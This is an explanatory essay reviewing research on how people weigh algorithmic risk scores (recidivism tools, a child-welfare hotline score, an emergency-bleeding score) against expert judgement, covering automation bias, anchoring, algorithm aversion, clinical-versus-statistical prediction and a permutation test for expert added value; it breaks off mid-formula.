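The score's influence is (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score. If people without the score say 40 per cent, the score is 20 per cent and people with the score say 28 per cent, the influence is −12 / −20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

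Whether that was too much depends on how good the score was. Green and Chen gave each forecast a reward of 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 30 per cent earns 0.91 if the defendant keeps to the terms and 0.51 if he does not.

| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
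| False alarms among defendants who kept to the terms | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people who saw it still did worse than if they had copied it, which suggests they believed it too little. But the differences in reward are small. People who saw the score did no better than someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant, who would have earned about 0.79, assuming that the defendants in the experiment broke their terms as often as those in the full records.

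Trusting a score is automation bias only when available information shows that the score is wrong. Green and Chen describe two forms of the bias. In an omission error, a person fails to notice that the system has gone wrong. For example, a hotline worker might overlook a missing jail record. In a commission error, a person follows the system without considering information that contradicts it. The worker might hear that the child now lives with a grandmother in another state, but still send an investigator to the old address because the bar on the screen is red. An experiment can detect a commission error only if participants have information that contradicts the tool. Green and Chen's participants saw only the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender, so they seldom had good grounds for disagreeing with it.

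### An exact number as a sign of confidence

In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), participants read 23 facts about each of 11 prisoners and estimated the risk of violent reoffending after release. They then saw a tool's prediction and could change their answer. In the first round, some of the 247 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw only a risk category, and others saw a category with a number. The AUC of the final answers was 0.62 without the number and 0.61 with it.

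That is at most weak evidence against the explanation, because on those 11 cases the tool's own AUC was only 0.61, about the same as the participants' before they saw its prediction. Even if the number had persuaded people to follow the tool more closely, their accuracy would hardly have changed. The researchers replaced two cases for the second round, which raised the tool's AUC to 0.75, but that round compared two kinds of number. People who saw a probability reached an AUC of 0.67, and people who saw the prisoner's position relative to other prisoners reached 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

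Green and Chen rounded every score in their experiment to the nearest 10 per cent and still found an influence of 0.61, so a score evidently does not need to look exact to be persuasive. An agency that replaces 31.4 per cent with 30 per cent should not expect the rounding alone to make its staff more cautious. However, none of these experiments varied the number of digits, so an exact figure might still be more persuasive than a rounded one.

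Where the number comes from may matter more. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, asked professionals why they had or had not trusted an algorithm's advice. The few who trusted it mostly said that it was accurate, although the researchers had tried not to hint at its past accuracy. They described it only as the work of computer scientists and criminal-justice researchers, based on thousands of past records. One respondent wrote, "The algorithm, I assume, is reasonably objective." Those who trusted the algorithm seem to have taken the description of its method as evidence that it worked.

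An exact-looking number can also mean different things to different readers. In Portela and colleagues' focus groups, specialists in criminology and prison work considered a reoffending risk above 30 per cent high, but some data scientists did not consider even 50 per cent high. Earlier research that the team reviews found that people perceived a risk of violence as higher when it was given as a frequency rather than a percentage. The hotline's "30 of 100 past families" may therefore alarm a supervisor more than "30 per cent" would.

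### The score as an anchor

The clearest demonstrations of anchoring use numbers that carry no information. In an experiment published in 2006, judges rolled a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight.

Another experiment applied the idea to COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10. Two groups of crowdworkers rated the same 40 defendants from Florida. The researchers lowered the displayed scores by three points for one group and raised them by three for the other, within the limits of the scale. The average rating was 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised scores. The two displayed scores for a defendant were never more than six points apart, so the gap between the groups' average ratings was at least a third of the average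 gap between the false scores they saw.

This shows that an incorrect score can mislead people who cannot check it. It does not prove that the score worked as an anchor in the way the dice did. People should raise their estimate of someone's risk when a usually informative tool rates it as high. The participants had no reason to suspect that the scores were false, so moving towards them was reasonable.

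A better test varies when people see the score but keeps the score itself the same. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) did this in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, using 531 crowdworkers and descriptions of real offenders from Pennsylvania. For 25 offenders, one group saw the description and the score together. The other group read the description and gave an estimate, then saw the score and could revise. If the score acts as an anchor, the group that saw it from the start should give final estimates closer to it.

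The result went the other way. People who saw the score first finished an average of 16.1 percentage points away from it. People who answered first started 18.8 points away and finished 13.3 points away. They also reported revising their estimates more often, in 59 per cent of cases against 36 per cent. The team suggests that writing an answer first may have made people more aware of the tool's influence. People may also have revised more because the screen showed them the disagreement and let them change their answer. Accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 57.4 and 57.6 per cent.

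Fogliato and colleagues cite a later experiment by Green and Chen in which people who answered before seeing the score predicted more accurately, so the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Recording the hotline worker's view before the score appears is still useful, because her supervisor can then see what she thought without it. But the supervisor should not assume the worker will resist the score once she sees it.

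Even an opinion recorded before the score is shown may not stay independent of the tool for long. Portela and colleagues found that participants' first answers moved closer to the tool's predictions as they worked through the 11 cases, although they had not yet seen the prediction for the case they were judging. They may have learned something useful about risk from the tool, or only learned to imitate it. An experienced worker who has seen thousands of scores may likewise give an opinion already shaped largely by them. Her agreement with a score would then be weaker confirmation than it seems.

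People may also try less hard when they know that a score is coming. In Portela and colleagues' second round, participants who never saw a score had an AUC of 0.65, while the first answers of participants who were about to see one as a probability had an AUC of 0.58. The researchers suggest that these participants put less effort into an answer they could revise. But the group without a score had only 17 members, so the gap could be due to chance.

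### Judging the tool and judging oneself

To give a score the right weight, a person needs some idea of how often it is right and how often she is. Green and Chen asked participants about both. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions performed worse. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had done on the 25 defendants they had seen, even though by chance it did much better for some participants than for others, with an average reward ranging from 0.69 to 0.91.

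Twenty-five cases are too few to judge any tool well, and someone who does not know how the cases ended has almost nothing to judge by. Fogliato and colleagues told participants the outcome after each of the first 14 cases, before the tool's scores appeared. People's opinions of their own accuracy matched their results while they got this feedback, but not after it stopped. The difficulty is therefore partly a lack of information. A hotline worker seldom hears what became of a family two years after the call, but an agency can supply that information.

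When people can't check an assessment against outcomes, they may judge it by whether they already agree with it. For a master's thesis, *Publics’ Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments*, Fine (2021) gave 361 Americans the summary of an arson trial. A neuroscientist had assessed the defendant from a brain scan, using either his own expertise or a machine-learning program, and had found a high or a low risk. On a nine-point scale, participants rated the assessment's accuracy at 5.37 when it found a high risk and 3.69 when it found a low one. The method was the same, but a high risk was closer to what most of them already believed. Whether the neuroscientist used his own expertise or the program did not significantly affect these ratings.

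People also tend to count the same fact twice. Green and Chen found that participants were more likely to go above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, although the tool had already used those facts. This contributed to a racial difference. Participants raised their estimate above the score in 30 per cent of predictions about black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants. A score higher than the participant's unaided estimate also had more influence when the defendant was black (0.68 against 0.54). Fogliato and colleagues looked for a racial difference in how people used the score and found none, so the evidence for a racial difference is less secure than the evidence for double counting.

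In Green and Chen's experiment, people who said the score had influenced them strongly had generally moved their estimates further towards it. Kennedy and colleagues' respondents were sometimes less consistent. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors", but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. A supervisor who wants to know how much her staff rely on the tool should ask them and also compare their estimates before and after they see its score.

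### A decision that is easier to defend

If the supervisor closes the call and the child is later hurt, an inquiry will ask why she ignored a score above the action threshold. If she investigates and finds nothing, few people will ask why she followed it. So she has a reason to follow the score even when she does not believe it. Green and Chen report an older argument that automation creates a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions, because people come to feel that the system is in charge.

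The best evidence for this explanation comes from Portela and colleagues' focus groups, which included psychologists and other staff of a justice department that uses a similar tool. The psychologists worried about how to present their evidence to judges, who might discard a professional's report in favour of the tool's result. Some staff said that when rating a prisoner, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a low rating on another so that the total matched the risk they thought appropriate. A judge who sees such a total may take it as independent support for the professional's opinion, although the professional adjusted the ratings to fit that opinion.

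Sharing the blame can also be a reason to prefer a human adviser. Fine cites research in which people seek expert advice to share responsibility when a mistake would have serious consequences. Whether this favours the human adviser depends on whose advice the agency or court accepts as an excuse. Kennedy and colleagues repeat a suggestion from legal commentary that by allowing the use of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court signalled to judges that such tools were reliable.

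None of the experiments described here directly tested the defensibility explanation. Green and Chen, Fogliato and colleagues, and Portela and colleagues paid crowdworkers partly for accuracy, and none of the workers had to explain a mistake to an inquiry. A proper test would compare participants who were told that a reviewer would question their decisions with participants who expected no review. Defensibility is a reasonable account of what some practitioners describe, but nobody will know how large its effect is until someone runs such a test with professionals.

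### When people reject a score

People may stop using an algorithm after they see it err, even if it is more accurate than they are on average, according to Portela and colleagues' summary of 2015 work by Dietvorst and others. This is called algorithm aversion. Fine compares it to a driver who forgives his own wrong turn but loses confidence in a satellite navigation system that makes the same one. The opposite tendency, preferring advice because it comes from an algorithm, is called algorithm appreciation, and Logg and colleagues reported it among lay people in 2019.

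Kennedy and colleagues tested which tendency prevails among 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work. Each respondent forecast whether defendants would commit another felony within two years, then received advice and could revise the forecast. The researchers randomly attributed the same advice to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the respondent. They measured the weight respondents gave the advice by how much of the gap between their first forecast and the advice they closed. For example, a respondent who moved from 50 to 45 per cent after advice of 30 per cent gave it a weight of 0.25.

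Most respondents trusted themselves more than any adviser, with 79 per cent giving the advice less than half the weight. But they gave the algorithm about 6 per cent more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12 per cent more than the survey. Lay people in an earlier experiment on a national sample also gave the algorithm about 6 per cent more weight than the judge. This preference for the algorithm is modest, and when the researchers instead measured how close the final forecasts came to the advice, the professionals' forecasts were only about one point closer to the algorithm's than to the judge's, which was not a significant difference.

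These findings are consistent with the work on aversion, because the respondents never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may trust a tool at first and stop trusting it after they see it make an error. On the hotline, staff are more likely to hear about a low-scoring family whose child was badly hurt than about a high-scoring family for whom nothing happened. If they judge the tool by the cases they hear about, they will see its missed harms and few of its false alarms.

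How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the task. In a second experiment, on warrants based on facial recognition, Kennedy and colleagues' respondents relied more on an algorithm than on anonymous informants or eyewitnesses. In a third, on the length of sentences, they gave an algorithm the same weight as a judge but relied most on prosecutors or an experienced probation officer. People may accept an algorithm's forecasts but still be reluctant to use it to choose a punishment, which depends on more than a forecast.

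Moral objections do not always affect what people decide. Fine's participants rated the machine's assessment of the arsonist as less ethical than the expert's (3.75 against 4.48 on the nine-point scale), but recommended similar punishments. This is weaker evidence that they relied on the machine than it appears, because punishments also did not differ significantly between high-risk and low-risk findings, so participants may have ignored the assessment whatever its source.

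In Fine's second study, 447 people judged bail cases assessed by an expert, a checklist or a machine. She told them that each method was 90 per cent accurate and had found a generally low risk. They recommended the expert most strongly, at 72 out of 100, followed by the checklist at 64 and the machine at 54. Their choices between release, bail and jail did not differ significantly by method. They set higher bail after the machine's assessment than after the checklist's, but not higher than after the expert's, and Fine thinks this may be a fluke.

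Expertise does not have a simple effect on how readily people follow a score. Portela and colleagues gave their second-round cases to 29 specialists in criminology or prison work and 25 data scientists. The specialists changed their answers in 37 per cent of cases after seeing the tool's prediction, compared with about 26 per cent for crowdworkers and 13 per cent for data scientists. Some of the specialists believed they were using the tool they knew from work, which may have made them more willing to follow it. Both professional groups were more accurate than the crowdworkers before they saw any prediction, so an experiment on crowdworkers is a poor guide to how well professionals predict.

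### What the experiments leave out

Most of the participants were lay people working quickly for small payments. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the median assessment took 10 seconds, even among people who had passed a check that they were reading the descriptions. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed that check. A supervisor reviewing a child's file may think harder, but she may also be tired and have many calls waiting.

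Short profiles favour the tool because they contain mostly the facts it uses, so a person can add little except error. A hotline worker, by contrast, has heard the caller's voice and can ask questions. Portela and colleagues' specialists complained that they could not explore or challenge the ratings in the cases they read, an important part of their normal work. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a professional who knows something the tool does not is right to depart from its score.

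The participants also made predictions rather than the decisions that judges and supervisors make. In the Pennsylvania records, courts weighed the seriousness of a drug offence as well as the offender's risk. They imprisoned 68 per cent of drug offenders charged with felonies and 21 per cent of those charged with lesser offences, although the two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate (47 and 45 per cent). Even within the experiment, participants who gave an estimate first moved it an average of 37 per cent of the way to the score, but changed their yes-or-no prediction in only 10 per cent of cases. A supervisor might raise her estimate of a family's risk and still close the call, so changes in estimates overstate how often a score would change a decision.

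### Noticing the effect in one's own work

A supervisor can check her own files for these effects by recording her estimate before and after she sees the score. If the second estimate is always about halfway between the first and the score, she is probably applying a habit. The data scientists in Portela and colleagues' focus groups said they handled disagreements this way. A fixed compromise ignores whether the worker has information that the score doesn't reflect, such as the grandmother's arrival. The supervisor can also compare her first estimates from this month with those from a year ago. If they have moved much closer to the scores, they are no longer a fully separate opinion.

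The reasons recorded on the file are also worth checking. A worker who writes "The score is 30 per cent, and there was an earlier report" counts the report twice if the tool has already used it. A worker who changes an input until the score looks right has stopped using the tool as a check on her judgement. If the only reason for an investigation is that closing the call would be hard to explain, the supervisor should ask what she would do if nobody were going to review the decision.

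The time people spend on a case is also a useful clue. Many people in the focus groups said that they hurried through the first few cases and slowed down when the tool disagreed with them. When the score and the first impression are wrong in the same direction, nobody has a reason to slow down. Reviewing a few files each month in which the two agreed would reveal some of these cases.

A supervisor who says that the tool "got it wrong last month" may be showing aversion. She may be thinking of a family with a 30 per cent score whose child never entered care, even though that score meant this was the more likely outcome. She should ask whether she would stop listening to an experienced colleague after one similar mistake.

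## Judging an expert opinion that comes with few reasons

The supervisor also has to decide how much weight to give the worker's note. "No immediate concern" gives her almost nothing to examine, so she may treat it as a formality and go by the band. That would be reasonable if the worker knew no more than the tool, but a serious mistake if the worker had learned something decisive on the phone.

### Why a short note is easy to dismiss

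A supervisor who doubts a worker's three-word note can only ask the worker to explain it. The worker may have taken thirty calls since writing it, and may give a reason that did not occur to her at the time. The score is easier to check because the supervisor can ask for a printout of its inputs, which may show that the jail record is missing.

The worker might also have written a different opinion on another day. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. They describe a 1970 experiment by Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the 11 test scales and turned the weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than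 the clinicians they were based on. Each formula contained no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from applying the clinician's own weights in the same way every time.

Some of the variation in expert judgements has nothing to do with the case. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study which found that judges gave young offenders longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.

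The note also gives no rate. The supervisor can compare 30 in 100 with her 20 per cent threshold, but she cannot compare "no immediate concern" with it. If she ignores evidence that has no number, she will follow the score by default, even if its rate came from 20 families in another county.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

Some people are very good at making judgements they cannot explain. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test was positive. The nurses at first could not say how they knew, but researchers identified a range of cues by taking them through particular incidents in detail. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed this with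 nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme based on the findings.

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as a form of recognition. The expert notices something in the situation that matches a pattern in memory, and recalls the answer with it. A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to say what distinguishes it from a cat. A hotline worker may similarly recognise a malicious caller from a tone of voice or an odd order of events.

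This research shows that unexplained skill exists, but gives little idea of how common it is. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, and they seldom count how often a hunch is wrong. Kahneman and Klein point out that people without skill are even less likely to know where their judgements come from. The worker's silence about her reasons is therefore consistent with both skill and guesswork.

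### The record of experts against formulas

The case for discounting experts goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with the forecasts of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the comparison a central question in applied psychology.

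Many psychologists of the time rejected the whole approach. Meehl quoted Gordon Allport, who thought it a fatal error to reason that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. The 80 per cent figure describes a group, as the rate for a score band does, but it is still a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing more about the person.

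The largest review comparing formulas with experts is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), in which Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was superior in 63 studies, the expert in 8, and neither in the other 65. Some of the formulas' largest advantages were in predicting suicide attempts, juvenile delinquency and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

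Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), wrote that the formula is almost invariably equal or superior, which fits 128 of the 136 studies. But the experts also did at least as well as the formula in 73 of the 136. An agency choosing between the two may reasonably pick the formula when they tie, because it is cheaper and more consistent. The supervisor, however, already has both the score and the worker's opinion, and a tie would mean that they are equally informative.

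Research on judges is mixed too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others that compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offences. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, would have reduced crime more than the judges did, much as Goldberg's formulas improved on his clinicians. But Ben-Michael and others (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simple nine-factor tool, made more mistakes than judges about who would reoffend. So the good record of formulas in general does not show that a particular tool is better than the people using it.

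Kahneman and Klein disagree with the usual conclusion from studies comparing experts with formulas, that experts are inept. Most of the studies concerned outcomes that are hard to predict from any available cue. A formula can detect weak cues that people miss, and it uses them consistently. People generally find simple, strong cues too if they have enough experience and quick, accurate feedback. The studies also cover only tasks for which someone could build a formula, which requires many similar past cases and a reliable measure of the outcome.

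### What each side knew, and the broken leg

Meehl's clinicians had more information than the formulas did, and their forecasts were still worse. This finding goes beyond the claim for formulas in Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, which is limited to predictions that the expert and the formula make from the same evidence. People seem to be better at collecting information than at combining several pieces of it into one forecast. A hotline worker may therefore be most useful for what she finds out, even if her overall impression of the family is unreliable.

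Average accuracy also reveals little about exceptional cases. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90 per cent estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare. Even if the data recorded them, 500 past evenings might not include one, so a computer would have no data for estimating their weight.

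The example justifies very few exceptions. Suppose the formula predicts a cinema visit on each of 100 evenings and is wrong on 10 of them. A friend of the professor overrides 20 of the predictions. Even if she catches all 10 mistakes, her other 10 overrides turn correct predictions into wrong ones, so there are still 10 mistakes. Overriding the formula reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of her overrides are right.

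A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because someone can name and check it, the formula doesn't include it, and it almost rules out the predicted outcome. A feeling that the professor seemed tired doesn't meet that standard. The grandmother who may have moved in with the family in the hotline call meets part of it. The supervisor could confirm her arrival by phone, and the county's records would not show it, but nobody knows how much a grandmother's presence lowers the risk.

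### Lay people against a court tool

In 2018 Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial tool used by courts, was right 65 per cent of the time. The result seemed to contradict decades of research, and the tool hardly seemed worth buying if untrained people could nearly match it.

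The task suited the participants. Each description contained only five facts (sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences), and these are among the best predictors. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so a participant who did not know the base rate and assumed it was 50% would have been nearly right about it.

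Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, changed these conditions one at a time. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, gave feedback to about half the participants, chosen at random, and told everyone the base rate. For the Florida defendants, they compared predictions of any new arrest with predictions of an arrest for violence, which is much rarer.

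| Correct predictions | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody will be arrested | 52% | 89% |

Without feedback, people greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the screen repeatedly showed them how rare violence was. Feedback corrected much of this overestimation. The tools did no better than always predicting no violence (last row).

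Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the good performance of Dressel and Farid's participants largely to the feedback. Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that feedback is only part of the explanation, because removing it lowered people's accuracy by just two percentage points when the base rate was 48 per cent. The balanced base rate and the short list of facts probably helped more.

To test whether more information helped, the team used two further sets of cases with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The extra information hardly improved people's predictions, but it did help the researchers' formula to rank offenders. In one set, 9 per cent of people on probation returned to prison. When participants saw the fuller descriptions and received no feedback, the half of cases they rated riskier contained 58 per cent of those who returned, compared with about 50 per cent for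 a half picked at random. The half rated riskier by the existing tool contained 74 per cent, and the half rated riskier by the researchers' formula contained 80 per cent.

These experiments show that people make poor use of a long list of facts. They do not test a professional's private knowledge, because every additional fact came from the tool's own list. The experiments on how people use scores have the same limit. Real files also contain irrelevant and contradictory material, which might mislead people further. The most useful finding for an agency is that showing people how past cases ended improved their estimates, while telling them the base rate did little. Lin and colleagues warn that feedback may stop a judge from overestimating risk without making her better at telling who is riskier.

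### Whether a fuller explanation means a better judgement

A fluent explanation can accompany a worthless forecast, though the supervisor would probably trust the worker more if she had written a full page. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and interviews. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well the man would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

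Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. If a neighbour, a teacher and an aunt all repeat the same rumour, the account will be consistent, and the person who writes it up may be very sure of it. Readers are then likely to trust the account more than they should. A worker with one sound observation may have much less to write.

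An expert's written reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research on judges who said they set bail by considering the charges, criminal record, employment and local ties, but whose decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. American federal courts claim to apply up to thirteen factors when they decide whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but seem to use only two. A long list of reasons can therefore describe what the writer believes should matter rather than what determined the outcome.

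This evidence against judging an opinion by its length is indirect. A direct test would compare how often forecasts with long and short explanations came true. Until someone does this for hotline calls, the supervisor should not trust the worker's opinion more because she wrote a page or less because she wrote three words. An explanation is useful when it contains a fact that someone can check, such as the grandmother's arrival, or reveals a mistake, such as counting an earlier report twice.

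### Checks on an unexplained opinion

The supervisor can start by asking whether the worker has had feedback on past cases. Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains reliable cues and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them through quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions they can specify. A 1992 review by Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among court judges, psychiatrists and college admissions officers. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks.

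A hotline worker may have the same mixture of skills. When she sends out an investigator, she may hear within days whether the child was in danger, so she could become good at recognising emergencies. She seldom hears what happened two years later. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true. A worker who closes calls and hears nothing more may take the silence as proof that she was right, although she would also hear nothing if a child was harmed and nobody reported it.

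The supervisor next needs to find out what the worker knows that the tool doesn't take into account. The research on nurses suggests asking about the incident rather than for a justification. "What did the caller say about who was in the house?" will probably yield more than "Why weren't you concerned?" If the worker mentions a detail, the supervisor can check whether it is on the tool's list of inputs and whether anyone can confirm it. She also needs to consider how strongly it bears on the outcome.

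She should also find out whether the worker formed her opinion before seeing the score, which the times recorded on the file may show. If the worker wrote her note after seeing the score, her agreement with it is weak confirmation. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the worker may have strong information or may just distrust the tool.

The most informative check is to see **how past overrides turned out**, but it takes the longest and is easy to get wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that evidence on when overrides improve decisions is limited, even in the much-studied American courts. One reason is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have offended on release. If the hotline agency closes a call, it may never discover harm that an investigator would have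 found, so a bad override can look like a good one. The county should therefore compare overrides with similar cases in which staff followed the tool, and search later hospital, police and school records as well as its own.

### A statistical test of what experts add

Counting who is right more often does not show whether an expert has useful private knowledge. Alur and colleagues give a simple model of the reason. The outcome depends on recorded facts X, unrecorded facts U and chance:

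outcome = X + U + chance

The tool uses only X, which it measures precisely. The expert sees both X and U but reduces each to "good" or "bad", and her judgement adds some random error. Her forecasts can be much less accurate than the tool's and still contain information about U that no tool built on X alone could supply.

The team tested this on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors either admitted each patient or sent them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates who will need treatment from nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease, and runs from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

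| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On these figures, a hospital that replaced the doctors' decision with a cut-off would get the most correct decisions at 7, but it would send home 27 per cent of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome. Doctors admit many patients needlessly to avoid that mistake, which lowers their count of correct decisions. Lower cut-offs are a fairer comparison with the doctors, and they still look slightly better.

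The test asks whether doctors can tell apart patients who look identical to the score. In symbols, its starting assumption is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. This means that once the nine facts X are known, the doctor's decision Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y. The test has five steps:

1. Pair up patients with the same values on all nine facts, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' wrong decisions across all the pairs.
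3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone. Then count the wrong decisions again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions have fewer mistakes than the real ones, counting a tie as half.

If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, their choice of which to admit of two patients who matched on those facts would be no better than chance, and shuffling the decisions would not add mistakes on average. So if shuffling nearly always adds mistakes, the doctors must have been using other information.

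The smallest run, with 100 pairs, can be worked out by hand. A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. There were six such pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in five of them. Randomly swapping or keeping each of the six gives 64 equally likely combinations. One has fewer mistakes than the real decisions and six have the same number. Counting ties as half, the result is (1 + 3) / 64, or 6.25 per cent. The team's simulation gave 6.1 per cent, which is suggestive but could be luck. With 1,000 pairs, a swap would change the number of mistakes in 44, and the doctors were right in 42 of those. The team put the probability of random swaps doing as well at below one in 1,000.

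The doctors therefore seem to have known something that no formula built on those nine facts could use. They may have known whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out. The result does not show how much combining the doctors' knowledge with the score would improve a hospital's decisions. It also applies to the doctors as a group, and some of them may have added nothing.

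The test's main weakness is that a decision can affect the outcome used to judge it. An admitted patient is more likely to have an urgent procedure because he is in hospital, which would make the admission look correct. The researchers reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that they could see whether discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem, but they acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that change the outcome. The test also needs many close matches, which are hard to find when a tool uses hundreds of inputs. In that case, an agency can pair people by their score, which tests whether the expert adds anything to that tool.

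### Applying the checks to the worker's note

The supervisor can begin by talking with the worker for two minutes. Suppose the worker says the caller mentioned a grandmother who moved in last week and now looks after the baby. The tool lacks this fact, and a phone call could confirm it. Suppose the file also shows that the worker wrote her note before the score appeared. Her opinion then deserves some weight, but the score covers two years and the grandmother may not stay that long.

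Suppose instead that the worker says only that the call "didn't sound like one of the bad ones". She may be right, in the way the nurses were, but nothing she has told the supervisor can be checked. Her past calls are now the best evidence. In an invented record, she has taken 100 earlier calls about families in the same band, and the county has followed each family for two years:

| Worker's note | Families | Child placed | Rate |
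|---|---|---|---|
| "No immediate concern" | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Some concern | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The tool put all of these families in the same band, but her notes separate them well. To apply the emergency-room test, the county could pair each of the 40 families with one of the other 60 that had the same predicted probability. Suppose that in 14 pairs only the family she worried about had a child placed, and in 4 pairs only the other family did. Randomly shuffled notes would do this well about once in 100 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

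The 15 per cent rate is below the 20 per cent threshold, but it comes from only 40 families. Wilson's formula gives a range of 7 to 29 per cent, so the supervisor cannot be confident that the true rate is low enough to justify closing the call. A more serious problem is that the worker's notes may have lowered the placement rate without identifying safer families. A child rarely enters care unless an investigator visits, and the county probably closed many of the 40 calls because of what she wrote.

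The supervisor should therefore look separately at the families that investigators visited regardless of what the note said, for example because county policy required it. If placements were also much rarer among those families when the worker had no concern, her three words are informative. If there is no such difference, the earlier 15 per cent gives no reason to depart from the score.

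## Combining the score and the expert opinion

If the worker's notes turn out to be informative, the supervisor still has to decide how far a three-word note should lower her estimate of the risk from 30 per cent. She needs to know what level of risk justifies an investigation and how strong the note is as evidence.

### Where the action threshold comes from

A general formula gives the action threshold for any pair of costs. Let p be the family's risk, C the cost of a needless investigation and M the cost of a missed harm. Closing the call has an expected cost of p × M, and investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The two are equal when

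p = C / (C + M)

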